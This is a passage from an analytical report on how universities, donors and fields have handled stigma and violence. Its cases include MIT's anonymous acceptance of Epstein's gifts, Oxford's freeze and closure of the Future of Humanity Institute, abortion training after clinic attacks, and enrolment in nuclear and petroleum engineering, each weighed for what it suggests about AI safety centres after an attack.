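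How damaging an association looks also depends on who is judging it. In 1961 SNCC accepted $5,000 from the Southern Conference Education Fund, which communists had helped to found in the 1930s. *Elite Philanthropy, SNCC, And The Civil Rights Movement* reports that the grant angered conservatives, although most liberals by then considered the fund respectable. A programme officer at Coefficient can easily distinguish researchers from people who commit violence, but Moskovitz also has to consider people who won't try to, such as those who mistook him for a supporter of Chesa Boudin.

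## How MIT handled Jeffrey Epstein's gifts and Oxford closed the Future of Humanity Institute

Universities can handle an embarrassing tie much more quietly than the donors who left Harvard and Penn in 2023, who mostly explained themselves in public. In 2013 MIT's administrators agreed to keep taking money from Jeffrey Epstein, a financier and convicted sex offender, as long as they did not publicise his name. At Oxford, the philosophy faculty stopped the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), a centre that studied AI risk, from hiring staff or raising money, and the institute closed four years later. Neither university was reacting to violence by a sympathiser, but an AI safety centre would face similar administrators after an attack.

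### Epstein's gifts to MIT

In 2008 Epstein pleaded guilty in Florida to soliciting prostitution and to procuring a minor for prostitution. MIT later hired a law firm to investigate its dealings with him, and the firm's team interviewed 59 people. The resulting *Report Concerning Jeffrey Epstein's Interactions with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology* (Braceras, Chunias and Martin, 2020) traced nine gifts that he made to MIT after his conviction.

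| Date | Amount | Whose work it supported |
|---|---|---|
| June and December 2012 | $100,000 in two gifts | Seth Lloyd, a professor of mechanical engineering |
| May 2013 | $100,000 | Joi Ito, director of the MIT Media Lab, to use as he chose |
| November 2013 | $150,000 | Joscha Bach, a research fellow at the lab |
| July and September 2014 | $150,000 in two gifts | Bach |
| 2015 and 2017 | $125,000 in two gifts | Neri Oxman, a professor at the lab |
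| June 2017 | $125,000 | Lloyd |
| Total | $750,000 | |

Epstein's gifts were tiny for MIT, which received more than $600m in donations in its 2019 financial year, but they mattered more to the people they supported. The Media Lab hired Bach largely because Epstein subsidised the cost.

Epstein used the 2012 gifts as a test. Other universities had refused his money since his conviction, and he told Lloyd he would send two payments "to see if the line jingles". Lloyd gave MIT's staff the name of Epstein's assistant but not Epstein's. Fundraising staff found Epstein's criminal record in a routine check that November, but nobody told the senior administrators, and MIT accepted the second payment in December.

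### The agreement to keep the gifts anonymous

Senior administrators did learn of the May 2013 gift. Jeffrey Newton, who ran fundraising, and two colleagues quickly concluded that MIT should not take Epstein's money. On 21 June a Media Lab staff member told Ito that the gift's return was "pretty close to a done deal". Ito wrote to Newton that day that he was developing the relationship and that a much larger gift might follow. Five days later Newton told him that MIT would keep the money.

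Newton had settled the terms with Gregory Morgan, MIT's general counsel, and Israel Ruiz, its treasurer. MIT would record each gift as anonymous, and Epstein was not to publicise it. The gifts had to be fairly small and unrestricted. Staff then removed Epstein's name from the records of the gifts he had made since his conviction. Nobody the lawyers interviewed could remember MIT making any other donor anonymous on its own initiative.

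There was a serious argument for the arrangement. Some of the people Ito consulted thought society was better off if money from bad sources paid for good work, and keeping the gifts anonymous was meant to stop Epstein from using MIT to repair his reputation. The administrators gained nothing personally and broke no rule, because MIT had no policy on controversial donors. It had considered several drafts starting in 2012, but Morgan said the committee responsible could never agree on one.

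Epstein ignored the terms and advertised his support for MIT on his websites. In 2014 his foundation also claimed credit for MIT projects he had not funded. The Media Lab told a Reuters reporter that those claims were false but did not volunteer that he had paid for other work, and nobody seems to have reconsidered the agreement.

The limit on size was generous. In December 2014 Ruiz told Ito that gifts under $10m would be acceptable, and by 2017 the figure was $5m a year. That year Morgan wrote that, in judging the risk to MIT's reputation, they should "assume that eventually everything becomes public". He then asked only whether the gifts were large enough to make MIT look dependent on Epstein, though people appalled by the source would hardly have cared about the amount.

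### What ended it

Media Lab staff had objected from the beginning. One warned Ito in March 2013, before the lab had received anything, and a professor later urged him to end the relationship. Ito kept inviting Epstein, who visited campus at least nine times, until there were more complaints in late 2017. Ruiz nevertheless approved a proposed $500,000 gift in September 2018, but it never arrived.

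Two months later the Miami Herald published a series on Epstein's crimes and his lenient plea deal. In February 2019 Media Lab staff began returning a $25,000 donation without first asking Ito, and within about a month MIT had decided to accept no more donations from Epstein.

MIT had known about Epstein's conviction since 2012, but by 2019 far more people knew about it, and the tie to him was much harder to defend. An attack could affect an AI safety centre in the same way. Universities already know that many AI safety researchers think AI could kill everyone, so an administrator could lose patience with a centre after an attack without learning anything new about the centre.

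Ito resigned in September 2019, two months after Epstein's arrest on sex-trafficking charges. Ruiz gave notice that December, and MIT put Lloyd on paid leave, according to MIT Technology Review's *Epstein update* (2020). The lawyers, hired by MIT's Executive Committee, found that President L. Rafael Reif had no part in approving the gifts, and the committee said it still had full confidence in him. It also praised the staff whose superiors had ignored their warnings.

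University administrators could learn from this that accepting money that later causes a scandal may end their careers, while refusing harmless money usually does them no harm, because nobody hears about the research it would have paid for. After an attack, they would therefore have a reason to turn down AI safety grants even if most of them thought the grants were fine.

The case also shows how much a determined insider can do. Newton was ready to return the money until Ito, a prominent director with high hopes for Epstein as a donor, talked him out of it. Ito's side had pointed out that Harvard took Epstein's money. In November 2013 a friend told Ito that Harvard had refused to let one of its professors accept it, but the lawyers found no evidence that Ito passed this on. Universities treat each other's decisions as evidence, which can be out of date or wrong. If one well-known university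 dropped an AI safety centre, others might follow without finding out why.

### Gift rules since 2019

MIT now reviews gifts much more systematically. It set up an interim committee of three senior administrators in 2019, and two faculty committees then worked out the rules. One of them recommended recording decisions as precedents, according to The Tech's *Ad hoc faculty committees formed in response to MIT’s Epstein ties release* (2021). In a six-month trial in 2021, the interim committee reviewed about 150 gifts and a group of senior staff nearly 600 smaller ones. Reif described the results in MIT's *Future of gift acceptance* but did not say how many gifts the reviewers refused. He made the committee permanent, with two seats for faculty.

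The reviewers use the two groups of questions in MIT's *Guidelines for Outside Engagements* (2021). The "red light" questions include whether a donor has funded gross violations of human rights or activities that compromise national security, and whether the gift would restrict academic freedom. The "yellow light" questions, which require more judgement, include whether the association could damage MIT's reputation, whether the gift could commit MIT to a "specific dogma or political agenda", and whether the person answering would be willing to defend the gift in public.

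One set of questions covers individuals and any foundation whose money comes from a single person, couple or family. Good Ventures would fall under it, while Coefficient, which now has several donors, would probably fall under the set for organisations. If either had given money to a protest group and a member of that group later attacked an AI executive, the donor would probably pass the red-light questions, because funding a peaceful group is not funding violence. The yellow-light questions would be harder, since almost any link to an attacker could damage a reputation. If the government had named the group as a terrorist organisation, even the national security question might be difficult.

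A reviewer who wanted to refuse a gift because of the attack would not need to mention it. MIT's *General Gift Acceptance Principles* let the university decline a gift that would harm its reputation, doesn't fit its priorities or would take too much work to administer. But the committee must keep a permanent record of its decisions and the reasons for them, according to MIT. This gives a centre some protection, because an administrator may hesitate to record a weak reason.

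Harvard's simpler safeguard against secrecy is a policy that it "will not accept a gift anonymously that it would not accept publicly", as quoted in Harvard Magazine's *New Harvard gift policy and more* (2020). An AI safety centre would do well to adopt the same rule. If its main donor became controversial after an attack, the centre might be tempted to keep the money and hide the donor's name, which would make a proper grant look shameful when somebody discovered it.

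### The freeze at Oxford

FHI had the opposite problem, because Oxford would not let it spend a donor's money. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the institute in 2005, and his book *Superintelligence* (2014) made the institute one of the best-known places for work on AI risk. Sandberg (2024), who worked there for most of its existence, describes its rise and closure in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* and warns that his history is neither unbiased nor complete.

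In 2018 Open Philanthropy gave FHI £13.3m, then the largest donation in the philosophy faculty's history. The institute grew to about 40 staff before the pandemic. But the faculty could process few new appointments and later froze them, so much of the grant was never spent.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2018 | Open Philanthropy makes its £13.3m grant |
| 2020 | The faculty freezes FHI's hiring and fundraising |
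| 2021 | FHI's largest team, which worked on AI governance, leaves Oxford |
| 2022 | FHI loses the ability to update its website |
| January 2023 | An old email by Bostrom containing racist remarks becomes public |
| Late 2023 | The faculty decides not to renew the remaining staff's contracts |
| 16 April 2024 | FHI closes |

The freeze was especially damaging because FHI hired researchers on two- or three-year contracts and extended only about 30% of them. Sandberg defends this practice because it let the institute take chances on unusual people at a university where dismissing anyone is nearly impossible. But a centre that depends on short contracts constantly needs permission to hire. If the university approved no new contracts or extensions, a centre with 36 researchers on three-year contracts, a third of which end each year, would have 24 researchers after one year, 12 after two and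 none after three, without any dismissals.

### Why Oxford closed it

Sandberg blames administrative friction between FHI's fast, informal way of working and the faculty's rigid rules and slow decisions. He says it once took 308 emails to get a small grant into FHI's account after both the funder and the university had approved it. The institute also found it almost impossible to hire senior people from outside philosophy. In his account, the governance team left to escape the faculty's restrictions and did well as an independent organisation, the Centre for the Governance of AI.

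Sandberg admits that FHI was partly at fault. It put too little effort into university politics, and it made serious missteps with other parts of Oxford because it misjudged how people there would take its messages. The philosophy faculty might reasonably have objected to running the payroll of a fast-growing institute that spent little time on its relationship with the faculty. Sandberg records the faculty's decisions but not its own reasons for them, so readers mostly have to guess at its side of the argument.

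Lack of money can't explain the closure, because FHI had a large unspent grant and the faculty had forbidden it to look for more. Dependence on outside money may still have contributed. In its early years FHI had to publish work that ordinary academics recognised, partly to pay its bills and partly to fit in. Open Philanthropy's money freed it from much of that pressure, and may also have given the faculty less reason to see the institute as its own.

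Reputational damage, the explanation most relevant to this report, was probably not the main cause of FHI's closure. Bostrom's email surfaced about three years after the freeze began and well after FHI's largest team had left, so it could not have caused either. The email might have influenced the faculty's decision in late 2023 not to renew the last contracts, as might the collapse of FTX a year earlier. But the institute was already much smaller by then, so a scandal would at most have hastened its closure.

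A milder stigma could have been present from the start. Sandberg recalls that many of FHI's topics once met with "sneers of derision". An administrator who thinks a centre's subject is silly will probably answer its emails more slowly than one who admires it, and neither may notice the difference. This makes administrative friction and stigma hard to tell apart. FHI's closure is weak evidence of how a university would respond to a sudden scandal, though much better evidence of what a university can do once it has lost interest in a centre.

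### How a university can leave without saying so

Oxford's philosophy faculty could restrict FHI without publicly accusing it of anything, because the faculty controlled appointments, permission to raise funds and access to money already granted. A university usually also controls a centre's offices and its right to use the university's name. Each refusal has an ordinary explanation, such as a busy personnel office or a shortage of rooms, and a centre can't easily prove that the real reason was embarrassment.

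An outside donor can do little about this. Open Philanthropy could give FHI £13.3m but couldn't appoint any researchers. Even if a donor replaced all the money another funder withdrew after an attack, hiring would still need a dean's approval. Funders could ask the university to commit to a number of posts before they pay, or let a grant move with the researchers if they leave.

Quiet exits can also take years to become public. Ough's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* recounts that when FHI closed, a short statement replaced its website. That statement, written by the institute, dated the freeze to 2020, about four years earlier. No university is publicly known to have cut ties with an AI safety centre in 2026, after the attack on Altman's home or the campaign against effective altruism. If one had started delaying appointments that summer, outsiders might not hear of it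 until the end of the decade. The numbers of posts advertised and contracts renewed would reveal a change sooner than official statements.

### What would protect a centre

Tenured professors are probably a centre's best protection. They are hard to remove, can keep supervising students after the centre closes, and vote in the department that decides its future. A degree programme also helps, because the university has promised its students several years of teaching and may earn fees from them. FHI paid for doctoral scholarships from 2018, but its scholars were studying for degrees in other parts of Oxford, which would continue without FHI.

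Public grants carry some prestige and show that people outside the field have judged the work worthwhile. Oxford still closed FHI, which had won a €2m grant from the European Research Council. A research grant, like a donor's gift, ends after a few years, and the researchers still need posts.

All of these protections have drawbacks. A centre that wants tenured staff has to hire people an existing department would choose, and those people have to publish in journals the department respects. Bostrom built FHI largely to shield researchers from such pressures, and some of its best ideas began as topics no department would have picked. The drawbacks would be much smaller for a group that tests language models than for one that studies human extinction.

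A research group can also leave its university. The Centre for the Governance of AI, which FHI had created, gave up Oxford's protection and kept operating after FHI closed. Much of FHI's research therefore continued elsewhere, but FHI had also given recruits a way into the field through a famous university, with a two-year programme for young researchers and doctoral scholarships. An independent nonprofit can pay a young researcher just as well, but it usually can't award a doctorate.

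## Abortion training in American medical schools

Abortion training in the United States gives some idea of what happens to a university subject when people are killing over it. The history of the Future of Humanity Institute can't show this, because the institute closed without any violence. Opponents of abortion burned and bombed clinics from the 1970s onwards, and from 1993 a few of them murdered doctors and clinic staff. Training had dwindled by 1993, but it later recovered with the help of student activists, a new accreditation rule and a very rich donor who avoided publicity.

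Abortion providers were the targets of this violence, so their position is more like that of AI companies than that of AI safety. Their experience is a better guide to how a stigmatised field survives than to how people treat a field whose sympathisers attack others.

### The decline in training

American doctors who specialise in obstetrics and gynaecology spend four years in a hospital residency after medical school. In the late 1970s about a quarter of these residency programmes required training in first-trimester abortion. *Abortion Training in Obstetrics and Gynecology Residency Programs in the United States*, by MacKay and MacKay, reports that the share with routine training fell from 23% in 1985 to 12% in 1991–92. But 70% of programmes offered some first-trimester training, about the same as before. Most of the programmes that dropped routine training had made it optional, and residents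 were less likely to get it when it was optional.

In the Los Angeles Times article *Programs to Teach Doctors How to Do Abortions Plummet*, Trent MacKay said that many students feared harassment by anti-abortion activists or had moral doubts about the procedure. Older doctors who could teach it were also retiring or dying. Training probably also declined because most abortions took place in separate clinics, where hospital residents seldom worked.

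The murders can't explain this decline, because they began after the survey. A subject can almost disappear from required teaching without anyone banning it if departments stop insisting on it. Most AI safety teaching is already optional, so a similar decline could happen without a university cancelling anything, and would show up mainly in enrolment.

### What the attacks did to clinics

Anti-abortion activists carried out more than 300 arsons, bombings, acid attacks and murders between 1973 and 2003, according to *Aftershocks*, by the economists Jacobson and Royer (2010). The paper combined federal records of attacks with county counts of abortions and providers from 1974 to 2000. It compared each of 140 attacked counties before and after its first attack, using other counties to estimate what would have happened without one. It also used monthly birth records, which show where a mother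 lives, to check whether women had gone without an abortion or travelled elsewhere for one.

| Outcome | Estimated change after the first attack |
|---|---|
| Providers outside hospitals, attacked county | Down 10–13% |
| Abortions outside hospitals, attacked county | Down 10–11% |
| Providers performing 400–999 abortions a year, attacked county | Down about 33% |
| Abortions outside hospitals, counties within 50 miles | Up by enough to offset about 65% of the fall |
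| Births to women living in the attacked county, 7–11 months later | Up about 1% |

Abortions stayed lower in attacked counties for years, but most women seem to have gone to a neighbouring county instead. Births soon returned to their earlier trend. Jacobson and Royer conclude that the attackers failed to obstruct abortion overall, though they placed a heavy burden on patients and staff. Attacking an AI company to slow the technology would probably fail in a similar way, since developers can move their work to other offices and data centres.

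Medium-sized clinics declined most. The very largest, which often belonged to a national chain, hardly declined, perhaps because they could afford repairs and guards. If AI safety groups faced a similar shock, a small institute with one grant would be in more danger than a programme inside a large university.

Fear seems to have mattered as well as fire damage, since costlier attacks did not produce larger declines. In the three counties where the first attack was a murder or attempted murder, the number of providers outside hospitals fell by over 75% relative to the population, but three cases are far too few for a reliable estimate. Providers in nearby counties did not pull back, which suggests that the fear was local.

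Jacobson and Royer's method removes any change that affected the whole country at once, so it could not detect whether a murder in Florida discouraged medical students in every state. The National Abortion Federation, which represents providers, cites a national drop from 2,380 providers in 1992 to 2,042 in 1996, or 14%. But the number of abortions also fell by about 10%, so some providers may have stopped for lack of demand.

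Violence can do much more damage to a very small field. In 2009 an anti-abortion activist murdered George Tiller, who provided abortions late in pregnancy in Wichita, Kansas, and his family closed the clinic for good. None of the earlier murders had permanently closed a clinic, perhaps because those clinics employed several doctors. After Tiller's death, only four providers still offered such abortions, according to a documentary cited by The Nation (2025), though others have since begun to. Some AI safety specialities also depend on a handful of people, and losing one centre could end a line of research even if it had little effect on the field as a whole.

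### Students who organised

In March 1993 a Texas anti-abortion group called Life Dynamics mailed a pamphlet of crude cartoons and jokes about abortion providers to 33,871 medical students. One joke ended with the advice to shoot the abortionist twice. Later that month an anti-abortion activist shot and killed David Gunn, a doctor, outside a clinic in Pensacola, Florida.

Jody Steinauer, then a first-year student at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), was furious about the pamphlet. She and some fellow students also realised their courses weren't teaching them about abortion. That year they founded Medical Students for Choice, with chapters at three medical schools. *This Date in UCSF History* (1999), in the campus newspaper Synapse, credits the mailing with creating the momentum for a national organisation.

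By Steinauer's fourth year of medical school, the group had more than 3,000 members at over 100 schools, according to Synapse's *This Date in UCSF History* (2019), which reprints an article from that time. Wear and Keck-McNulty, in *Medical Students for Choice*, later counted 7,000 affiliated students. In *Our History*, Medical Students for Choice now claims over 13,000 members and curriculum changes on 100 campuses. Joining a student group is easy, so these figures are better evidence of sympathy than of how many members went on to perform abortions.

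The same threat seems to have frightened some students and angered others. MacKay described students who avoided training because they feared harassment, while Steinauer organised in response to it. Nobody counted the students who chose another speciality, so the growth of her group doesn't show that the violence increased recruitment overall. But with only about 2,000 providers in the country, a few determined medical students could make a large difference.

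The same could be true of AI safety because the field is small. If an attack put off 500 mildly interested students but brought in 50 who were willing to spend a career on the problem, the field might have more researchers despite having fewer members. But the new recruits would be less typical of students, and a field of people who joined in anger may find it harder to persuade everyone else.

### A new rule and a training programme

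The effort to restore training began before the murders, so violence can't be the only cause of what came later. In 1991, according to the Los Angeles Times' *More Abortion Training Urged by Health Group*, the main professional body for ob-gyns and the National Abortion Federation convened a group of doctors and public health experts, who called for abortion to become part of ordinary medical training.

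On 31 July 1995 the council that accredits American residencies adopted a standard that took effect in 1996. According to the text in the National Abortion Federation's *Affirmative Provisions in Support of Abortion Training*, "access to experience with induced abortion must be part of residency education". Residents and programmes with a religious or moral objection could opt out, and a programme could send its residents elsewhere for the training.

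When abortion training was optional, residents who wanted it had to ask, which revealed an interest their colleagues might disapprove of. Where training became routine, only residents who objected had to speak up. This probably made it easier to take part, even for residents whose opinions about abortion stayed the same.

It is unclear how quickly the rule worked. A survey at the end of the 1990s found more training, but a providers' organisation had sent it out, and the rule had given directors a new reason to say they complied. *Abortion training in US obstetrics and gynecology residency programs* provides later evidence that training increased after 2004, though many residents still graduated without enough of it. Of the 190 directors who answered its survey, more than a third said their programmes did not provide routine training, and nearly 80% reported restrictions, most often from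 hospital policy, according to Contemporary OB/GYN. More than 20 years after the rule, compliance was far from complete, but routine training was several times as common as in 1992.

In 1999 Uta Landy of UCSF set up the Ryan Residency Training Program to help departments provide what the rule required. It first gave them money and advice, and later only advice and a professional network, according to slides by Steinauer, by then a UCSF professor. UCSF Bixby Center's *Kenneth J. Ryan Residency Training Program in Abortion and Family Planning* lists 58 programmes by July 2010. Steinauer, Simonson and colleagues report in *Abortion Care Services and Restrictions in Academic Teaching Hospitals* that the United States had 107 by 2022, or 36% of all ob-gyn residencies, and that these programmes had trained 14,000 doctors.

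A separate fellowship trained future professors and researchers. UCSF took the first fellow in 1991, and the program later spread to about 30 leading medical schools. UCSF says it is now an accredited two-year speciality called complex family planning. Doctors who complete it can therefore list it as an ordinary medical qualification.

AI safety has fellowships but nothing like the accreditation rule. The nearest equivalent would be a required unit on AI safety in every computer science degree, which students could take without joining a society or identifying with a cause. But no single body can impose one, because computer science departments can mostly teach what they like, whereas hospitals have to satisfy their accreditor to keep training residents. Funders could still copy the Ryan programme by paying a department's starting costs on condition that it takes over the teaching. The subject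 would then be in the department's own budget if the donor left.

### A donor who avoids publicity

The Susan Thompson Buffett Foundation, which the investor Warren Buffett and his wife established in 1964, is the largest private funder of abortion work in the United States. It gave away $624m in 2018, more than the Ford Foundation, according to Inside Philanthropy's *A Quiet Giant, the Susan Thompson Buffett Foundation Gives Big*. It spent about $344m on abortion in the United States between 2003 and 2018.

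The foundation has funded Medical Students for Choice. In 2018 it also gave about $28m to the Society of Family Planning, a professional society that supports the fellowship. InfluenceWatch, a conservative watchdog, reports that the society spent around $1.27m on the fellowship in 2019. Some of that money probably came from the Buffett foundation, though the figures aren't detailed enough to confirm it.

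The foundation does not talk to journalists, and its website describes only its scholarships in Nebraska. Some grantees reportedly had to agree not to discuss it. Talking Points Memo's *Warren Buffett Secretly Funded A Revolution In IUD Research And Use* relays a Bloomberg report that its gifts had to remain anonymous. The secrecy was never complete, however, because foundations must list their grants in public tax filings. Inside Philanthropy used those filings to piece together much of the foundation's giving, and an anti-abortion leader has called Buffett the "sugar daddy of the entire pro-abortion movement".

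The Buffett foundation's silence may have spared it much trouble, even though its opponents knew about the grants. Moskovitz spent days in 2024 explaining his decisions in public, but the foundation explained almost nothing, so it seldom had to defend an individual grant. The family also believed strongly in the cause, and Buffett regarded women's control over their fertility as a right and an economic necessity. The same person has run the foundation since 1987.

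AI safety's main donor, Coefficient, would find this kind of anonymous giving hard to imitate because it publishes its grants. Critics also already accuse the field's funders of secretly coordinating a campaign, and anonymous giving would make that charge more believable.

This history also does not show that concentrated funding is safe, because a field whose donor left after five years might have produced no national programme to study. If a donor has a 5% chance of leaving each year, the chance that it stays for 20 years is about 36%. The Buffett foundation's support shows that one committed donor can be enough, but an AI safety group would be unwise to assume that it has such a donor.

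### Trained doctors who do not practise

Many doctors who received the training did not become providers. In a later survey of 463 doctors who had trained in Ryan programmes, 41% were performing abortions and another 19% said they would if their practice allowed it. Only 8% did not want to, and the rest said that the work fell outside their practice or that a colleague did it. The response rate was 60%, so the true share of providers could be lower if doctors who performed abortions were more likely to reply.

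Employers' rules were a common obstacle. In the same survey, 226 doctors reported that their practice or hospital group restricted abortion. Those who would have performed abortions if their practice allowed it outnumbered those who did not want to by more than two to one.

An AI safety fellow could similarly finish a course intending to stay in the field, then find that the university departments or government offices with vacancies would rather not be associated with it. The number of fellowship graduates wouldn't show this, so programmes would need to ask alumni several years later what work they do and what work they wanted.

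### After the Dobbs ruling

In June 2022 the Supreme Court's decision in *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization* ended the constitutional right to abortion and threatened training far more broadly than the attacks had. About 45% of ob-gyn residency programmes, with more than 2,600 residents, were in states that had banned abortion or were expected to, according to Steinauer and colleagues. Nearly 70% of programmes in restrictive states faced significant limits on first-trimester care, one of the researchers said in Healio's *Ryan program directors report significant barriers to abortion training after Dobbs* (2024).

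Some residents travelled for training, much as patients had travelled after attacks on clinics. The 19th (2024) reports that 125 doctors from other states trained at Ryan programmes in the year after the ruling. Residency lasts four years, so the 2,600 residents amount to about 650 per class. If all 125 doctors came from states with bans and each resident needed the training once, Ryan programmes elsewhere had room for roughly a fifth of a class. Many training sites were already full.

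Donors gave more in response to the ruling, according to Inside Philanthropy's *With Roe v. Wade Overturned, Who Is Funding the Fight*, although groups that provided services wanted steadier funding. But money could not make the training legal in states with bans. AI safety donors could face the same limit if a government stopped public universities from hosting the work, because centres at those universities couldn't accept grants of any size.

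### Violence against a field and violence in its name

The murders of abortion providers won providers sympathy as victims, which helped them politically. According to Smith College's *NOW & THEN*, Congress passed the Freedom of Access to Clinic Entrances Act in 1994 largely in response to Gunn's death. Students who joined Steinauer's group could see themselves as standing up to people who wanted to frighten them. If someone attacks an AI company, that sympathy will go to the company.

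AI safety's position would be more like that of the peaceful anti-abortion organisations, which shared a belief with the killers and had to explain why it did not justify killing. Operation Rescue, which organised mass blockades of clinics, never formally endorsed violence, but its slogan was "If you think abortion is murder, act like it." Critics make a similar point about AI when they ask what a frightened listener is supposed to do after hearing that a company is about to kill everyone.

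The history also complicates PauseAI's argument that lawful movements restrain people who might otherwise act alone. Jacobson and Royer note that most early clinic attackers acted alone, and that attacks became more frequent in the 1980s as organised anti-abortion groups appeared. The groups may have encouraged the violence, or both may have resulted from frustration at the failure to overturn *Roe v. Wade*, the 1973 ruling that established the right to abortion. Either way, organised outlets did not prevent the attacks. However, some of those outlets were blockades and invasions of clinics, which are very different from writing to a legislator.

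The murders also led to penalties for nonviolent activists. The 1994 law covers physical obstruction as well as force and threats, so sitting down in a clinic doorway became a federal crime. A similar law to protect AI companies would mainly affect protest groups such as Stop AI and would have little effect on university laboratories.

The anti-abortion movement survived all this. It won its main legal aim in 2022, 29 years after Gunn's murder. In 2025 Trump pardoned 23 people convicted under the 1994 law, and the Justice Department said it would enforce the law for abortion clinics only in "extraordinary circumstances", according to the National Abortion Federation's *NAF 2025 Violence & Disruption Report*. But the movement had the support of many churches and most of one major party, and AI safety has no comparable base.

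The anti-abortion movement's political survival doesn't show whether donors and members stayed with its peaceful groups after 1993. The studies described here follow clinics, doctors and students, not the movement's finances. For AI safety, the most useful comparison would be how the yearly incomes of groups that lobbied and groups that blockaded clinics changed after each murder. Even a rise would be hard to interpret, because Bill Clinton, who supported abortion rights, became president seven weeks before Gunn died, which gave opponents of abortion a separate reason to donate.

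An attack on an AI company could bring sympathy to some people in AI safety and stigma to others, because some of the field's researchers work at those companies. If a safety researcher at OpenAI were injured, colleagues might become more determined to continue. Campaigners outside the company who had warned of the same danger as the attacker would be expected to answer for the attack.

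## Student numbers in nuclear and petroleum engineering

Nobody counted the medical students whom anti-abortion violence frightened away from providing abortions. Nuclear and petroleum engineering have much better records of student numbers, covering decades in which many Americans came to associate nuclear power with accidents and oil with climate change. If a bad reputation keeps students out of a field, the effect should be visible in those numbers.

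Jobs also disappeared in many of the same years, so a student who avoided petroleum engineering in 2016 may have disapproved of oil companies or may just have noticed that they were laying off engineers. Stigma would be the more likely explanation if enrolment fell while pay was good and employers were hiring, or if it fell more among students with strong moral views than among their classmates.

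### Nuclear engineering since the 1970s

The Oak Ridge Institute for Science and Education (ORISE) and its predecessors have surveyed American nuclear engineering departments since 1972. The table combines the figures in ORISE's *Nuclear Engineering Enrollments & Degrees Survey Data 50-Year Trend Assessment, 1966-2015* (2017) with those from its annual surveys.

| Year | Bachelor's degrees in nuclear engineering |
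|---|---|
| 1978 (peak) | About 865 |
| 1984 | Probably at least 650 |
| 2001 (lowest) | 120 |
| 2010 | 443 |
| 2012 | 610 |
| 2015 | 652 |
| 2019 | 622 |
| 2021 | 444 |
| 2022 | 454 |

The 1984 figure is inferred from Oak Ridge Today's *ORISE report shows nuclear engineering graduation rates rebounding in 2015* (2016), which describes 652 degrees as the second-highest number since 1984.

The decline began before the March 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a Pennsylvania power station. Total enrolment, including graduate students, peaked at nearly 3,900 in 1975, and the number of third- and fourth-year undergraduates peaked in 1977. By then, utilities had almost stopped ordering reactors, and they later cancelled many of those they had ordered. The class of 1984, most of whom would have started college about a year after the accident, was still about three-quarters the size of the class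 of 1978.

Most of the fall came after 1984, which makes the 1986 explosion at Chernobyl, in the Soviet Union, a more likely cause. But American utilities were also finishing the last of their 1970s reactors in those years and had no new ones to build, so nuclear engineers would have had less work even without Chernobyl.

By 2000 only about 1,215 students were enrolled, and the number of programmes had fallen from 77 to 38, so students at many universities could no longer choose the subject. By 2015 enrolment had risen to more than 3,450, but there were still only 35 programmes. Department closures can evidently outlast the slump in demand that led to them.

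Bachelor's degrees in nuclear engineering rose fivefold between 2001 and 2012. During this period the federal government was offering subsidies for new reactors and funding nuclear scholarships and research, and power companies were planning to build again. ORISE also mentions openings in nuclear medicine, the need to replace retiring engineers and nuclear power's appeal as a carbon-free energy source. Because jobs, funding and reputation all improved in the same period, the recovery, like the decline, is hard to attribute to any one of them.

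The Fukushima disaster of March 2011 is a somewhat cleaner test, and it seems to have put off relatively few American students. Those who started college that autumn would normally have graduated in 2015, when universities awarded nearly as many nuclear degrees as in any year since the early 1980s. The number of third- and fourth-year students fell by 19% between 2012 and 2015, but cheap natural gas was making American nuclear plants unprofitable at the time. ORISE still counted more than 600 bachelor's degrees every year until 2019.

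The latest figures are less encouraging and less complete. ORISE's *Nuclear Engineering Enrollments and Degrees Survey* reports that bachelor's degrees fell 25% between 2012 and 2022. Only 31 of the 35 programmes supplied degree figures for the most recent edition, so missing data may account for part of the decline. Doctorates reached a record 211 in 2022, according to Nuclear News' *ORISE report focuses on nuclear engineering degrees and enrollments* (2024), but many of those students would have chosen the field years earlier.

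### Petroleum engineering since 2014

Petroleum engineering grew quickly during the shale boom, when American companies hired engineers to open new oil and gas fields. Then the price of oil crashed. Lloyd Heinze of Texas Tech University surveyed petroleum engineering departments every year, and JPT, a magazine for petroleum engineers, published his figures. The 2014 and 2015 oil prices come from Reuters' *Oil bust saps U.S. students’ enthusiasm for petroleum degrees*.

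| Autumn | Undergraduates in US petroleum engineering | Oil price |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 11,474 | Around $100 a barrel before the crash |
| 2015 | 11,069 | About $45 |
| 2016 | 8,712 | Still low |
| 2017 | 6,263 | Recovering |

This looks like an ordinary response to a slump. Most students already committed to a degree finish it, so enrolment turns later than the oil price does. In the 1980s, too, enrolment peaked more than a year after the oil price, and companies then hired few people for about 15 years.

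The later decline looks more like stigma, because students stayed away even though pay was high and employers were hiring. Enrolment fell for a seventh year in a row even though oil had climbed above $90 a barrel, according to JPT's *Petroleum engineering continues to drop*. Business Insider, relaying a Wall Street Journal report, put the total decline since 2014 at 75%, although the average petroleum graduate earned 40% more than the average computer science graduate. Heinze told JPT that more than 90% of students at Texas Tech already had jobs when they graduated.

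The job market is another possible explanation. It had recently collapsed, and students choosing a degree have to consider their prospects over a whole career. Jennifer Miskimins, who heads the petroleum department at the Colorado School of Mines, also thought the shift to cleaner energy put off many students and parents. According to World Oil's *ESG focus leads to dwindling numbers of new petroleum engineers*, she said they were not necessarily environmentalists but expected oil and gas to be obsolete in five or ten years. That is a worry about jobs, even if climate policy is the reason for it. High pay doesn't show which explanation is right, because a shortage of graduates raises pay whatever its cause.

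Heinze once expected only 200 to 400 graduates a year for the next decade or so, but numbers began to recover. JPT's *More Students Going Into Petroleum Engineering Programs* reports 660 students due to graduate, far below the peak of 2,615 in 2017, but also a 13% rise in first- and second-year students. Heinze thought word had spread that seniors were getting jobs. At Texas A&M University, undergraduate enrolment rose from 395 in autumn 2024 to 477 a year later. The industry's reputation had not obviously improved, so the rebound is evidence that hiring matters more than reputation.

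The recovery is still small. Hart Energy's *Energy enrollments inch higher* reports 745 first-year students in 2024, less than a quarter of the 3,206 who started in 2015, though the two counts may cover different universities. Stigma could explain part of the gap, but so could automation and mergers, which have reduced the number of entry-level jobs. Heinze also thought the industry had never needed as many graduates as it got at the peak.

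Miskimins did see signs of stigma. In JPT's *From Classroom to Oil Patch*, she described third- and fourth-year students who had stayed in their degree although friends still questioned the choice, and said many departments were now coaching students on how to respond. She also said that mining was in worse shape than petroleum, and that young people thought of any work below ground as old and dirty, which is not a moral objection.

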